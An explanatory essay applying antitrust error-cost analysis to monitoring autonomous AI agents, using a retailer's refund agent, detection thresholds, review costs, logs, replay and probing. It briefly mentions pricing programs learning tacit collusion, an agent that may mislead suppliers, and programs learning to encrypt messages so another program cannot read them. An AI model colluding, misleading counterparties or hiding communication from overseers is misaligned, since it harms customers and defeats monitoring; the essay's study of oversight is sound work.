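# False positive and false negative costs in the oversight of autonomous AI agents

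## How error costs determine an oversight threshold

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, editing files or moving money. An overseer, which may be a person, a firm, a public authority or another piece of software, reviews those actions. Overseers sometimes stop or penalise acceptable conduct, and sometimes let harmful conduct through. Economists and antitrust lawyers have weighed the same two mistakes for about fifty years, and antitrust courts came to tolerate some harmful business conduct because they could not prove it reliably or remedy it cheaply. Engineers can record, rerun and test an agent's conduct, which raises the question of whether the same tolerance makes sense for agents.

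A retailer might use an AI agent to read complaints, look up orders, issue refunds and pay suppliers' invoices. The retailer is the agent's deployer, the firm that puts it to work and answers for it. Monitoring software passes or blocks each payment before it goes out. If the software blocks a refund to a customer who returned a broken kettle, that is a false positive, meaning acceptable conduct that the overseer flags, blocks or penalises. The customer waits, complains and may shop elsewhere next time. If the software lets the agent pay a forged invoice, that is a false negative, meaning harmful conduct that the overseer lets pass.

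The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that the overseer flags or blocks. Recall is the share of harmful actions that it catches, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful. A detector can have very high recall and very low precision if it catches nearly all harmful actions but flags far more acceptable ones.

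### The basic rule

Let p be the probability, on the evidence to hand, that a particular payment is harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Blocking the payment costs C_FP if it was acceptable, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of letting it through is p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

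p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both does not change it. If a false positive costs $5 and a false negative costs $1,000, the threshold is about 0.5%. If the false positive instead costs $200, the threshold rises to 16.7%.

The legal scholar John Kaplan applied the same reasoning to trials in 1968. Koppl's *Comment on Laudan* (2018) summarises Kaplan as saying that the right standard of proof depends on how bad it is to acquit a guilty person relative to convicting an innocent one. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give Kaplan's formula as P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg and Di are those two harms. Dividing the top and bottom of the retailer's threshold by C_FP gives the same formula. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) also derives it for an AI system that decides whether a dead donor's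 kidney should stay in the usual allocation sequence.

An overseer can therefore be right to block a payment that is probably fine. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) illustrates this with a bank that handles credit card transactions. If the bank approves a fraudulent transaction, it loses the whole amount. If it refuses an honest one, it loses $20 in customer annoyance plus the 2% it would have earned. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20, since it may prevent other frauds. With these figures in the formula, the bank should refuse a $100 transaction when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 transaction when it exceeds about 4%. The refund agent's overseer has the same reason to vary its threshold with the size of the payment.

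Civil courts mostly ask whether a claim is more likely than not, a threshold of 50%. That threshold minimizes expected losses only when the two errors cause equal losses. *An Enquiry Meet for the Case* (Salop, 2017) gives an antitrust example in which conduct will bring consumers $10 million if it is beneficial and cost them $20 million if it is harmful. With a 40% chance of harm, permitting the conduct loses consumers $2 million on average, even though it is more likely to help than to hurt.

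### Base rates and precision

The probability p mixes what the overseer knew beforehand with what it learned from the particular payment. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, pulls the two apart. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it when the act is harmful, divided by the probability of seeing it when the act is benign. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds of harm by this ratio to get the odds after the evidence. Writing b for the base rate, the rule becomes: block when

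likelihood ratio > [(1 − b) / b] × [C_FP / C_FN].

The first bracket is the odds against harm before anyone has looked at the payment. When harm is rare, these odds are high, and only strong evidence or very unequal costs will outweigh them. Sometimes costs alone are enough, as in Kaplow's medical example. The odds are four to one that a patient is healthy, and the test is worthless (it has a likelihood ratio of one), but treatment does a hundred times more good to the sick than harm to the healthy. The required ratio is 4 × 0.01, or 0.04. The test's ratio of one exceeds this, so the doctor should treat.

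Suppose the retailer's agent makes 100,000 payments, of which 100 are harmful, and each harmful payment that gets through costs $1,000. The detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 90 harmful payments and misses 10. It also blocks 1% of the 99,900 acceptable payments, or 999 of them. Of the 1,089 payments it blocks, only 90 are harmful, so precision is about 8% even though the false positive rate is only 1%.

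| | No oversight | False positive costs $5 | False positive costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful payments that pass | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of those payments | $100,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Acceptable payments blocked | 0 | 999 | 999 |
| Cost of those blocks | $0 | $4,995 | $199,800 |
| Total | $100,000 | $14,995 | $209,800 |

If a false positive means a short delay and an apology, costing $5, the detector cuts the retailer's losses from $100,000 to about $15,000. If it means a lost customer or a supplier who halts deliveries, costing $200, losses rise to about $210,000, and the retailer would do better with no oversight. The break-even cost is about $90 per false positive, because the detector prevents $90,000 of harm but wrongly blocks 999 payments.

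The likelihood-ratio form gives the same answer. A flag is 90 times as likely on a harmful payment as on an acceptable one (90% against 1%). The odds against harm are 999 to one, so the required ratio is about 5 when a false positive costs $5 and about 200 when it costs $200. A ratio of 90 is therefore enough in the first case but not in the second. Low precision does not prove that a detector is bad. A precision of 8% is well above the 0.5% threshold that applies when a false positive costs $5, but below the 16.7% threshold that applies when it costs $200.

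The base rate matters as much as the quality of the detector. With the same recall and false positive rate, if only 10 payments in 100,000 are harmful, precision drops below 1%, and the detector pays for itself only if a false positive costs less than about $9. If 1,000 are harmful, precision is 48% and the break-even cost of a false positive is about $909.

A detector's probabilities also reflect the base rate in its training data. Developers often train detectors on a much higher share of harmful examples than the agent will produce, so that there are enough to learn from. Elkan proves how to correct the resulting probabilities, assuming that harmful and acceptable cases each look the same in training as in use. If a detector trained on an even mixture gives a payment a 90% chance of being harmful, the likelihood ratio is nine, and the probability at the retailer's base rate is about 0.9%.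 An overseer who took the 90% at face value would block the payment under either cost assumption, which would be a mistake at $200. Underestimating the probability also costs money. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which studies when a language model should hand a decision to someone else, proves that expected cost rises if the model overestimates or underestimates its own accuracy by a constant amount, and that larger errors raise it more.

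This calculation applies to a payment that has not yet gone out. Penalties for past conduct need a different one, because their main effect is on what people do next. Kaplow imagines lowering the evidence requirement slightly, then compares the social benefit of deterring more harmful acts with the benefit lost by discouraging beneficial ones. The result depends mainly on how many people change their behaviour, not on how common harmful acts were among the cases at hand. A regulator that fined the retailer for every forged invoice might make it more careful, or might lead it to stop using agents for refunds. Salop concedes that courts will find such effects hard to measure. He suggests they start by treating the two errors as about equally costly, then depart from that in areas where deterrence justifies it.

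### The cost of the oversight itself

Economists use "error-cost analysis" to mean choosing the rule that minimises the total expected cost of false positives, false negatives and administration. In Manne's *Error Costs in Digital Markets* (2020), administrative costs include those of making and enforcing rules, obtaining and weighing evidence, and complying. For the retailer, they are the costs of software, storage and staff. In the $5 case, the detector saves about $85,000 over 100,000 payments, so it is worth running if it costs less than about 85 cents a payment.

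*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a model in which each human review costs a fixed sum and each unreviewed action carries some expected harm. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review every action when the expected harm exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. For example, if each payment by a refund agent has a one in a thousand chance of losing $1,000, the expected harm is $1 per payment, so checking them all by hand makes sense only if each check costs less than $1. But errors can spread, as when a wrong entry in a customer's account leads the agent to make a second wrong refund. The harm from each unreviewed action then grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews, and reviewing only some actions can be the cheapest policy. In the paper's low-stakes case, where harm is a third of the review cost, the best policy is to review about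 a fifth of actions. When harm is four fifths of the review cost, it is best to review nearly all of them.

In the model, every reviewed action counts as safe, which overstates how reliable reviewers are. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) instead assumes that a reviewer becomes less reliable as the queue of escalated actions grows, so the best threshold depends on how many the reviewer has already read.

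Asking a person to review a payment also changes the formula, because a review takes the same time whether or not the payment is acceptable, while a block does damage only if it is. *Act or Escalate?* therefore sets the threshold for escalating at the cost of escalation divided by the cost of a wrong action, rather than by the sum of the two. If a review costs $5 and a wrong action costs $1,000, the difference is negligible. It matters more when reviews are expensive. The overseer often has to choose between passing, investigating and blocking.

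### Moving the threshold and improving the evidence

If each false positive costs $200, the retailer can raise the detector's threshold instead of switching it off. Most detectors give each payment a score, and the overseer chooses the score above which payments are blocked. Suppose a higher threshold blocks only 0.1% of acceptable payments but lowers recall to 60%. The detector then blocks about 100 good payments and lets 40 bad ones through. At $200 per false positive, the total cost is about $60,000, well below the cost of no oversight. The same threshold would be a poor choice if a false positive cost $5, because the total would be about $40,500, compared with $15,000 at the original threshold.

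The loose setting beats having no oversight if a false positive costs less than the $90 break-even, but it beats the strict setting only if a false positive costs less than about $33, because it catches 30 more harmful payments and blocks about 900 more acceptable ones. Between $33 and $90, the strict setting is the best of the three options. An overseer should therefore apply the threshold to the least suspicious payment it is about to block, because averaging over all its flags makes a detector that is set too loosely look better than it is.

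Kaplow draws the evidence as two overlapping bell curves, one for benign acts and one, further to the right, for harmful acts. The threshold is a point on the horizontal axis. Moving it right reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and moving it left does the opposite. No threshold change can reduce both kinds of error, but better evidence can, because it reduces the overlap between the curves. Suppose the detector can also read the customer's order history and the messages the agent was answering, and now has 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. It misses five harmful payments and stops about 100 acceptable ones. The total cost is about $5,500 if a false positive costs $5 and about $25,000 if it costs $200. In both cases, this is lower than the total for either setting of the old detector.

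Salop observes that a decision maker needs many fewer pieces of evidence if each points the right way 90% of the time rather than 55%. In the refund agent's case, the retailer needs a likelihood ratio of 200 when a false positive costs $200. If the pieces of evidence are independent and all agree, three of the 90% kind are enough to reach that ratio, but it would take 27 of the 55% kind.

Before borrowing a threshold from the law, overseers should therefore find out whether they can get better evidence about an agent than about a person. Maureen Ohlhausen, then at the US Federal Trade Commission, suggested in 2017 that the law treat an algorithm as it would treat "a guy named Bob" who did the same thing. Gal and Padilla (2024) reply in *A General Framework for Analyzing the Effects of Algorithms* that the same conduct can affect competition quite differently when an algorithm engages in it,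 and that this may justify different legal treatment. Besides these differences in effects, agents and people also differ in what an overseer can find out about them, because of three techniques.

A log is the stored record of an agent's inputs, actions and tool results. If the deployer keeps it, the log also includes the agent's stated reasoning, which is the text a model writes while working out what to do. A log can hold all the information the agent had when it approved an invoice, which is more than the emails and ledger entries a human clerk leaves.

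Replay means restoring an earlier state and running the agent again, either unchanged or with one thing altered. For example, replay can test whether an agent would still pay an invoice with a different name on it, which is impossible to test in the same way with a human clerk.

Probing means giving an agent constructed situations to learn how it would act in them. An employer can test a clerk this way only once or twice before she remembers the test and talks about it. An overseer can test an agent with thousands of forged invoices, using fresh copies that don't remember the earlier ones.

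### Where the method comes from

Legal economists usually trace error-cost analysis to Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). Kaplan had already derived a standard of proof from the costs of the two errors. Ehrlich and Posner asked how precise legal rules should be, and they added a third cost. In the passage that Manne quotes, they add up the loss from activities society wants to prevent, the loss from deterring desirable ones, and the cost of producing and enforcing the rules, including litigation. A precise rule costs less to apply than a general standard but produces more errors, both by catching conduct it should allow and by missing conduct it should catch.

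Manne credits Paul Joskow and Alvin Klevorick with bringing the approach to antitrust in 1979, though Horowitz had published *Decision Theory and Antitrust* in 1977. Joskow and Klevorick wrote about predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out rivals and then raises its prices. A court has to guess whether a low price is the start of such a scheme or just competition. They proposed choosing the policy with the lowest expected sum of error and implementation costs, and concluded that no single rule would be best for every market. To reduce administrative costs, they suggested that courts first ask whether the firm could ever recover its losses, since that would settle most cases without a long inquiry into the firm's costs.

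Frederick Beckner and Steven Salop generalised the point about inquiry in 1999. More information makes a costly mistake less likely, but gathering it also has a cost, so a rational court continues only while the savings from fewer errors exceed that cost. A court that followed them would also decide by expected error costs instead of applying the more-likely-than-not standard in every case.

Whether this arithmetic leads to leniency or severity depends on the costs entered. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, calls decision theory a neutral economic tool and complains that antitrust conservatives have tilted its use against intervention. Much of the dispute concerns a premise Frank Easterbrook added in 1984, that markets correct monopoly more readily than courts correct their own mistaken condemnations.

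## The case for tolerating conduct that cannot be proved

The standard example of harm that antitrust law leaves alone is a pair of petrol stations facing each other across a road. Each pays $3.00 a gallon, charges $3.10 and sells 1,000 gallons a day, for a daily profit of $100. The first owner raises her price to $3.30, and the second can see the new price from his forecourt. If he stays at $3.10, he takes her customers, but only until she notices and lowers her price again. If he matches her price and drivers buy 5% less, each station sells 950 gallons and earns $285 a day, so he raises his price too.

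Either owner could then cut to $3.29 and sell all 1,900 gallons. Over a sixteen-hour day that owner would earn $551 instead of $285, but the rival across the road would respond in perhaps an hour, after the owner who cut had gained about $17. If both prices then fell back to $3.10, each station would earn $185 a day less than before. Both owners therefore keep their price at $3.30, although they have never spoken.

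Economists call this tacit collusion, and lawyers often call it conscious parallelism. Drivers pay 20 cents a gallon more, just as they would if the owners had met and fixed the price. Agreeing to fix the price would have been a crime under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US statute against agreements that restrain trade. Without an agreement, the owners have not violated it, and the Supreme Court said in Brooke Group (1993) that conscious parallelism is "not in itself unlawful".

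In White v. R.M. Packer (2011), drivers accused four of the nine gas stations on the island of Martha's Vineyard of fixing prices, which averaged 56 cents a gallon more than on nearby Cape Cod. The drivers lost. According to Sethi's *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, they had no evidence of an express agreement, and the appeals court attributed the similar prices to how easily each station could watch and respond to the others.

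### Why matching prices prove little

Competing stations move their prices together too. If the refinery charges 20 cents more, both owners will probably raise their prices by that much the same day. A matching increase is then about as likely under competition as under collusion (a likelihood ratio close to one), so a court learns little from it about whether the owners colluded.

The Supreme Court has applied this reasoning at progressively earlier stages of a lawsuit. In Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount (1954), several film distributors had refused to supply new releases to a suburban Baltimore cinema. The cinema's owner wanted the judge to rule for it because the refusals matched, but the Court said it had never treated parallel behaviour as conclusive proof of agreement. In Matsushita v. Zenith (1986), American television makers alleged that Japanese rivals had conspired to sell below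 cost. The Court held that a plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude independent action before the case can go to trial. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), telephone customers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Court dismissed the suit on the complaint alone, because it described parallel conduct without facts that suggested an agreement.

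In Matsushita, the Court also gave a reason for resolving doubt in the defendant's favour. The accused firms had charged low prices, which antitrust law usually encourages. In a passage that Manne quotes, the Court warned that wrongly inferring a conspiracy is especially harmful because it discourages the kind of competition antitrust law exists to protect.

Plaintiffs can still win with a "plus factor", such as proof that a firm did something that would have been against its own interest unless its rivals had promised to do the same. Page complains in *Communication and Concerted Action* that courts have listed many plus factors but remain vague about what concerted action is. The vagueness persists partly because the Supreme Court still treats a "tacit agreement" as unlawful but mere interdependence as lawful, according to Page's *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act*.

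### What a court could order

Even if a court were certain that the two station owners were colluding tacitly, it would still have to tell them what to do differently. Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued in 1962 that no workable order exists. A seller with few rivals, like a seller with a hundred, picks the most profitable price given everything it knows. It also considers how its rivals will react, which it can hardly avoid doing. In Sethi's arithmetic, if one of a hundred equal sellers cuts its price and doubles its sales, each rival loses about 1% of its business, but if one of three does so, each rival loses half.

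If a court forbade gas stations to post their prices, rivals would find it harder to match one another, but drivers would also find it harder to choose the cheaper station. Alternatively, the court could set the price itself and revise it whenever the cost of crude oil changed. In *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?*, a speech she gave as acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, Ohlhausen (2017) quotes a 1992 appeals court that asked how a judge could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. She saw "no sensible remedy". Authorities instead try to block mergers that would leave a market with too few sellers, and prohibit competitors from exchanging confidential information.

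Richard Posner, then a law professor, replied to Turner in 1969 that firms that collude without talking still choose to collude. He compared them to someone who advertises a $10 reward for a lost dog. Whoever returns the dog accepts the offer without negotiating, and a station that follows its neighbour's price increase accepts an offer in much the same way. If collusion is a choice, fines can discourage it without the court having to set any price. Posner thought proof was the larger obstacle, because a court would have to infer collusion from economic evidence alone.

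Turner, too, accepted that firms can agree through their actions. *Conscious Parallelism and Price Fixing*, a 1985 law review article, reports that he and Posner both thought courts put too much emphasis on finding an agreement. They disagreed about what would happen if the law prohibited tacit collusion. Posner later moved closer to Turner's view. As the judge in a 2015 case about text-message prices, he treated follow-the-leader pricing as lawful and asked how a seller forbidden to collude tacitly was supposed to decide what to charge.

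### How often a court would be wrong

Easterbrook (1984), in *The Limits of Antitrust*, extends Turner's case for leniency from one kind of conduct to any business practice whose effects a court cannot work out. He begins by observing that cooperation is common. Partnerships and supply contracts join people who might otherwise compete, and one large oil company coordinates more activity than the average cartel. A judge looking for harmful cooperation has no benchmark for the right amount. Firms often can't explain their own practices, since they try dozens and keep the profitable ones. Easterbrook doubts that twelve economists with all the data and an unlimited computer budget would agree on whether a given practice helps consumers.

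Easterbrook then works out what happens when fallible courts judge a practice that is usually harmless. His example is tying, in which a seller supplies one product only to buyers who also take another. If 5% of tying arrangements are harmful and courts misjudge 10% of both the harmful and the harmless ones, then out of 100 arrangements they would rightly condemn 4.5 of the five harmful ones and wrongly condemn 9.5 of the 95 others. About two in three condemnations would be false positives. Easterbrook thought the true error rate might be higher than 10%, because appeals courts reversed 17.3% of civil antitrust cases in 1983 even though they left most factual findings alone.

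The example treats the cases that reach court as a random sample of tying arrangements. Baker objects that enforcers and plaintiffs choose cases because something about them suggests harm. If half of the arrangements in court are harmful, the same 10% error rate gives nine correct condemnations for every mistaken one.

Baker also points out that a practice may look harmless because firms fear the existing rules. He cites a 2014 study by Alexander MacKay and David Aron Smith of the minimum resale prices that manufacturers impose on shops. The Supreme Court dropped the automatic federal ban on them in 2007, but some states kept their own. MacKay and Smith followed more than 1,000 categories of consumer products. Where prices changed, they were usually higher, and sales usually lower, in the 15 states most likely to apply the lenient rule than in the nine most likely to keep the ban. Joshua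 Wright, then a federal trade commissioner, questioned how much the study proved, because it did not establish systematically which manufacturers were setting minimum prices in the lenient states.

Manne, who founded the International Center for Law and Economics, restates Easterbrook's position for digital markets and puts more weight on judges' ignorance. He argues that in cases that reach court, judges usually don't know how likely harm is or how large the harm or benefit would be, because the same conduct can help consumers in one market and hurt them in another. Critics answer that game theory has made many harmful strategies recognisable since the 1980s. Manne replies that these models mostly show that harm is possible, and that a generalist judge who has to choose between them may end up less certain than before. He expects false positives to be more likely and more harmful where firms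 are innovating, because wrongly condemning a firm's conduct also discourages the next new product.

Ignorance on this scale makes every estimate of error costs doubtful, including the estimate that false positives cost more, so it can't by itself justify favoring leniency. Manne bases that preference on Easterbrook's claim about how long the two kinds of error last.

Easterbrook wanted courts to ask a few simple questions before any long inquiry, starting with whether the defendant has the power to raise prices. GTE Sylvania, a television maker, spent more than a decade in court over the territories it assigned to its dealers, although it sold only about 5% of television sets in the United States and had more than 100 rivals. If the court had first asked whether Sylvania had the power to raise prices, it could have ended the case at once.

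### Which mistakes correct themselves

Easterbrook argues that a monopolist's high prices attract new competitors, so the harm from a false negative shrinks over time. A false positive becomes a precedent that threatens every other firm using the practice, and the practice's benefits may be lost for good. Courts are also slow to discover such mistakes. Once a practice is illegal, a firm accused of it will usually deny having done it rather than explain why it was useful, so judges seldom hear the evidence that might change their minds.

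McChesney (2010), in *Easterbrook on Errors*, applies the same reasoning to cartels. Each member gains by undercutting the others, so a cartel that the law fails to punish should fall apart. This reasoning fails for the two petrol stations, because their signs are so visible and the response so quick that undercutting is barely profitable. Ohlhausen observes that secret discounts, by contrast, would give rivals a strong reason to undercut one another. Price-setting software can respond even faster than the stations, and in some experiments pricing programs have learned to keep prices high without any instruction to collude.

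Baker compares how long the two kinds of mistake last. A study of 81 international cartels convicted since 1990 found that they lasted more than eight years on average, whereas Easterbrook had written that cartels rarely last five. Antitrust enforcement ended four fifths of them, so many would have lasted longer without it. The Supreme Court took seven years to abandon one bad precedent, Appalachian Coals, and ten to overrule another, Schwinn. Even before the Court overrules a decision, lower courts often narrow it, and firms that cannot use the best practice may find a second-best one that costs little more.

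False negatives can also become precedent. For about a decade, most lower courts upheld settlements in which makers of brand-name drugs paid generic rivals to delay their products. The Federal Trade Commission estimated that these settlements cost consumers about $3.5 billion a year. The Supreme Court rejected the lower courts' approach in 2013.

Easterbrook's defenders can answer some of these objections. Authorities had caught and convicted the 81 cartels, and Easterbrook would still ban that conduct outright. He cites a government study in which enforcement against cartels lowered prices by 4% to 10%. And some precedents do last. The automatic ban on minimum resale prices, which he regarded as a mistake, stood from 1911 to 2007, although the Court began to narrow it by 1919.

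Still, the evidence supports a weaker asymmetry than the one he proposed. A 2020 article in Regulation, the Cato Institute's magazine, calls his approach fundamentally sound but proposes adjusting his view of the relative harms of too much and too little enforcement. Manne praises case-by-case judging because it absorbs new economic learning, but the better it does so, the less permanent a mistaken condemnation will be.

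Easterbrook also argues that false positives do more damage while they last. If a market sells 1,000 units at $10 each, which is also what they cost to make, banning a practice that would save $1 a unit loses $1,000. Allowing a practice that raises the price to $11 and cuts sales to 900 loses about $50 on the usual calculation, which counts only the 100 lost sales. The remaining buyers pay $900 more, but this is left out because the seller gains the same amount. An overseer whose job is to protect buyers would count the full $950, and the two errors would then cost almost the same.

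### Four premises, applied to AI agents

The argument for tolerance depends on four premises, and each has a counterpart in the oversight of AI agents. The table uses the retailer's refund agent as an example.

| Premise | In antitrust | For the agent's overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is ambiguous | Matching prices fit both competition and collusion | A refund to a new bank account fits both an honest customer and a fraud |
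| No remedy targets the harm alone | A court could only hide prices or set them | The overseer could only switch the agent off or approve every payment by hand |
| False negatives correct themselves | High prices attract new sellers | A customer, bank or auditor notices a wrong payment and reverses it |
| False positives persist | A precedent threatens every firm that uses the practice | A blocking rule binds every copy of the agent, and nobody sees what the blocked actions would have achieved |

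Ambiguity matters most, because clearer evidence leaves much less unprovable conduct to tolerate. In the tying example, an error rate of 1% instead of 10% would give about five correct condemnations for each mistaken one, even though only 5% of the arrangements are harmful. An overseer who sees only an agent's payments is in much the same position as the court in the Martha's Vineyard case. Logs, replay and probing might improve the overseer's position if they can separate honest refunds from fraudulent ones.

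The retailer also has more remedies than a court facing two petrol stations. It can lower the agent's refund limit, take away a tool or change an instruction without affecting the rest of the agent's work. Sethi argues that courts could likewise order firms to avoid collusive pricing algorithms without controlling prices. Turner's difficulty still applies when useful and harmful conduct depend on the same ability. An agent that bargains well with suppliers may also be good at misleading them, and the retailer might not be able to stop it misleading them without making it worse at bargaining.

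Few of a refund agent's mistakes correct themselves the way Easterbrook expected monopolies to. Competition among retailers won't recover money paid on a forged invoice. Someone has to notice the payment, and the chance of that depends on who lost money. A customer whom the agent overcharges will probably complain, but one it refunds twice may keep quiet.

A mistaken block is easier to undo than a Supreme Court precedent because the retailer can rewrite its own rule in an afternoon, but it will do so only if it learns of the mistake. Easterbrook's point about firms that stop defending a forbidden practice applies here. If developers train an agent never to issue large refunds, the agent stops producing the cases that would show that some large refunds are right.

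### "A guy named Bob"

In her speech, Ohlhausen applies the antitrust position to software almost unchanged. She imagines a desert town in 1970 with three petrol stations and no others for 150 miles. Every Monday at six, one owner raises the price on his sign by five cents, and at ten he lowers it again. If the other two start to follow him and all three keep the higher price, nobody has broken the law. This would still be legal if the owners bought binoculars to read one another's signs. Ohlhausen sees a single firm's pricing algorithm the same way, as a tool for watching the market and reacting to it.

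Ohlhausen introduces her test with an example of conduct she would condemn, in which competing firms send their confidential pricing plans to one outside vendor, whose algorithm then sets prices to suit the whole industry. She tells her audience to replace the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob isn't allowed to collect the plans and tell everyone what to charge, the algorithm probably isn't either. The test therefore gives courts no reason to treat software more leniently or more strictly than people.

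Courts have since extended this tolerance to competitors that use the same software. In Gibson v. Cendyn (2025), as Sethi describes it, a federal appeals court held that hotels subscribing to the same price-recommendation service had engaged only in conscious parallelism. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

Ohlhausen expected investigators to change their methods, as they had when businesses moved from paper to email, but she thought the legal rule could stay the same. Turner and Easterbrook had tied the rule to what a court could find out and what it could order. The law tolerates the man with the ladder partly because no court can reliably tell why he, or the neighbour who follows him, chose that price.

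## The case for stricter rules when conduct can be inspected

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2018) imagines two online booksellers that each install a program to set prices. Neither manager understands the program or knows that the other has bought one. Each program tries out different pricing rules and favours those that earn the most, and eventually both booksellers charge more than they would under competition. In Harrington's view, the managers have not broken Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because they never agreed on anything. He therefore looks for a rule that would apply to the programs themselves.

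### A strategy that someone can read

Harrington, an economist, defines collusion by firms' strategies, not their prices. Firms collude when each keeps its price high to reward the others for doing the same, and cuts its price to punish them if they cut theirs. A high price alone proves little, since regulation can also produce one. To identify collusion between the two petrol stations, a court would have to know what one owner would have done if the other had lowered her price, and that plan exists only in his head.

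Courts therefore look for communication. In 1974 an estate agent named John Foley gave a dinner for nine leading agents in his county and announced that he would raise his commission from 6% to 7%. Many of his guests soon did the same, and a court convicted them. A firm may have a good reason to announce a price increase in public, but Foley told only his competitors. Harrington regards such talk as a useful sign of collusion because competing firms can easily do without it.

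Convicting firms on price data alone would do harm in two ways. If two competitors' costs fell on the same day, both would want to cut prices at once, but one might wait for fear that a court would take simultaneous cuts for a conspiracy. Wrongful convictions would also weaken deterrence, because obeying the law would do less to protect a firm from conviction, and nothing if courts convicted at random.

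When a program sets the price, its strategy is in the code. Harrington proposes an outright ban on pricing programs with certain properties. Investigators could prove a violation by reading the code, or by feeding the program market data and observing the prices it sets. For example, they could hold costs and demand fixed, change the rival's price, and compare the results. A ban would also be workable because a programmer can remove a rule from a program, whereas a judge can't order a manager to forget about competitors.

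The hard part is deciding which properties to ban. Harrington suggests comparing bans by their likelihood ratio, the probability that a ban covers a collusive program divided by the probability that it covers a competitive one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pricing programs are collusive. A ban on every program that uses rivals' prices might cover 48 of the 50, but also 600 of the 950 competitive ones, for a ratio of about 1.5. A ban on copying a rival's price exactly might cover only 30 collusive programs but just 19 competitive ones, for a ratio of 30. The narrow ban produces far fewer false positives but misses 20 collusive programs, so Harrington does not recommend simply choosing the ban with the highest ratio.

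Harrington gives exact price matching as an example of a property that might belong on the list. Firms that colluded over petrol and groceries have used it, and he knows of no theory of competition that produces it. When a rival raises its price, demand for a competing firm's product grows, so the firm usually raises its own price too, but by less. For example, it might respond to a 10% increase with a 5% increase.

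To find the rest of the list, he proposes that researchers run many learning programs in simulated markets and look for properties that appear when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive. They would then forbid those properties and run the markets again. A good ban would make high prices rarer without distorting competitive ones.

### When to change a presumption

Gal and Padilla also consider practices other than collusion. They argue that algorithms change the costs of both errors and information, so the best legal presumption may change too. A court should presume a practice illegal if the harmful explanation for it is sufficiently more plausible than the beneficial one, and legal if the reverse is true. If the two are about equally plausible, it should presume neither.

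A court also has to decide whether to let the parties challenge a presumption with evidence from the particular case. Gal and Padilla would exclude that evidence only if the cost of gathering and assessing it exceeds the expected cost of the errors the presumption would otherwise cause. Suppose a presumption of illegality is wrong in one case in ten and each wrongful condemnation costs $1 million, so the expected cost of error is $100,000 per case. The court should apply the presumption without hearing experts if it would take $300,000 of their testimony to settle whether a particular firm is an exception, but it should hear them if they can settle the question by rerunning the firm's software for $20,000.

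Gal and Padilla want stricter rules for several practices, including predatory pricing. In 1958 the economist John McGee argued that predatory pricing rarely makes sense. If a firm with 90% of sales and a rival with 1% both sell below cost, the large firm loses $90 for every $1 the rival loses. US courts therefore require plaintiffs to prove that the large firm could later recover its losses, and few can. But McGee assumed that the large firm must offer everyone the low price. If an algorithm lets the firm cut prices only for the customers most likely to switch, say 3% of the market, the loss falls from $90 to about $3. Gal and Padilla want courts to examine only the sales made below cost, not the firm's overall profit, and they doubt that plaintiffs should still have to prove the firm could recover its losses. They concede that selective price cuts might also reassure a new competitor by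 showing that demand has not fallen across the whole market.

Some rules may need to become laxer, as in merger review. Many authorities will block a merger that harms customers in one market even if it benefits customers in another. Algorithms that estimate what each customer would pay can split a market into hundreds of smaller ones, some perhaps with a single customer. With many more markets to check, an authority is more likely to find one in which somebody loses, so applying the rule strictly could block a merger that helps nearly everyone.

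Inspection can therefore justify both a stricter presumption and a better opportunity to rebut it. Gal and Padilla recommend fewer outright bans where algorithms make evidence easier for enforcers to obtain, which fits poorly with Harrington's proposed ban. But he leaves open a version in which a firm could defend its program by showing its benefits. The retailer's overseer could similarly hold every refund to a new bank account and release it as soon as the log shows that the customer confirmed the change.

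The recommendation reverses if algorithms make evidence more expensive to gather. Gal and Padilla cite an experiment at Google in which programs learned to encrypt their messages so that another program could not read them. If pricing programs hid their dealings this way, investigators might have to spend more on each case, and outright bans would become more attractive.

### Three tests for pricing algorithms

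Sethi argues that the old problems of proof and remedy do not arise with a pricing algorithm, because experts can examine how it sets prices and the firm can redesign, retrain or delete it. On this view, using a collusive algorithm would count as the avoidable act that turns lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful "tacit agreement", so Congress would not need to pass a new law.

Sethi's answer to Ohlhausen's binoculars example shows what is new in the argument. A petrol station owner who watches his neighbour's prices through binoculars may intend to undercut her or to follow her, and a court can't tell which by examining the binoculars. If he uses a pricing algorithm instead, the algorithm contains the rule that sets his price based on hers.

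If programmers wrote the pricing rule by hand, Sethi would have experts read it. The Federal Trade Commission alleges that Amazon used a program called Project Nessie to predict whether other online shops would follow a price increase. Amazon allegedly raised its price when they were likely to follow, and the program reversed the increase if they didn't. The commission estimates that Nessie earned Amazon more than $1 billion in profit between 2016 and 2018. It also alleges that Amazon switched the program on and off at least eight times. Sethi infers from this that a court could order Amazon to switch it off for good.

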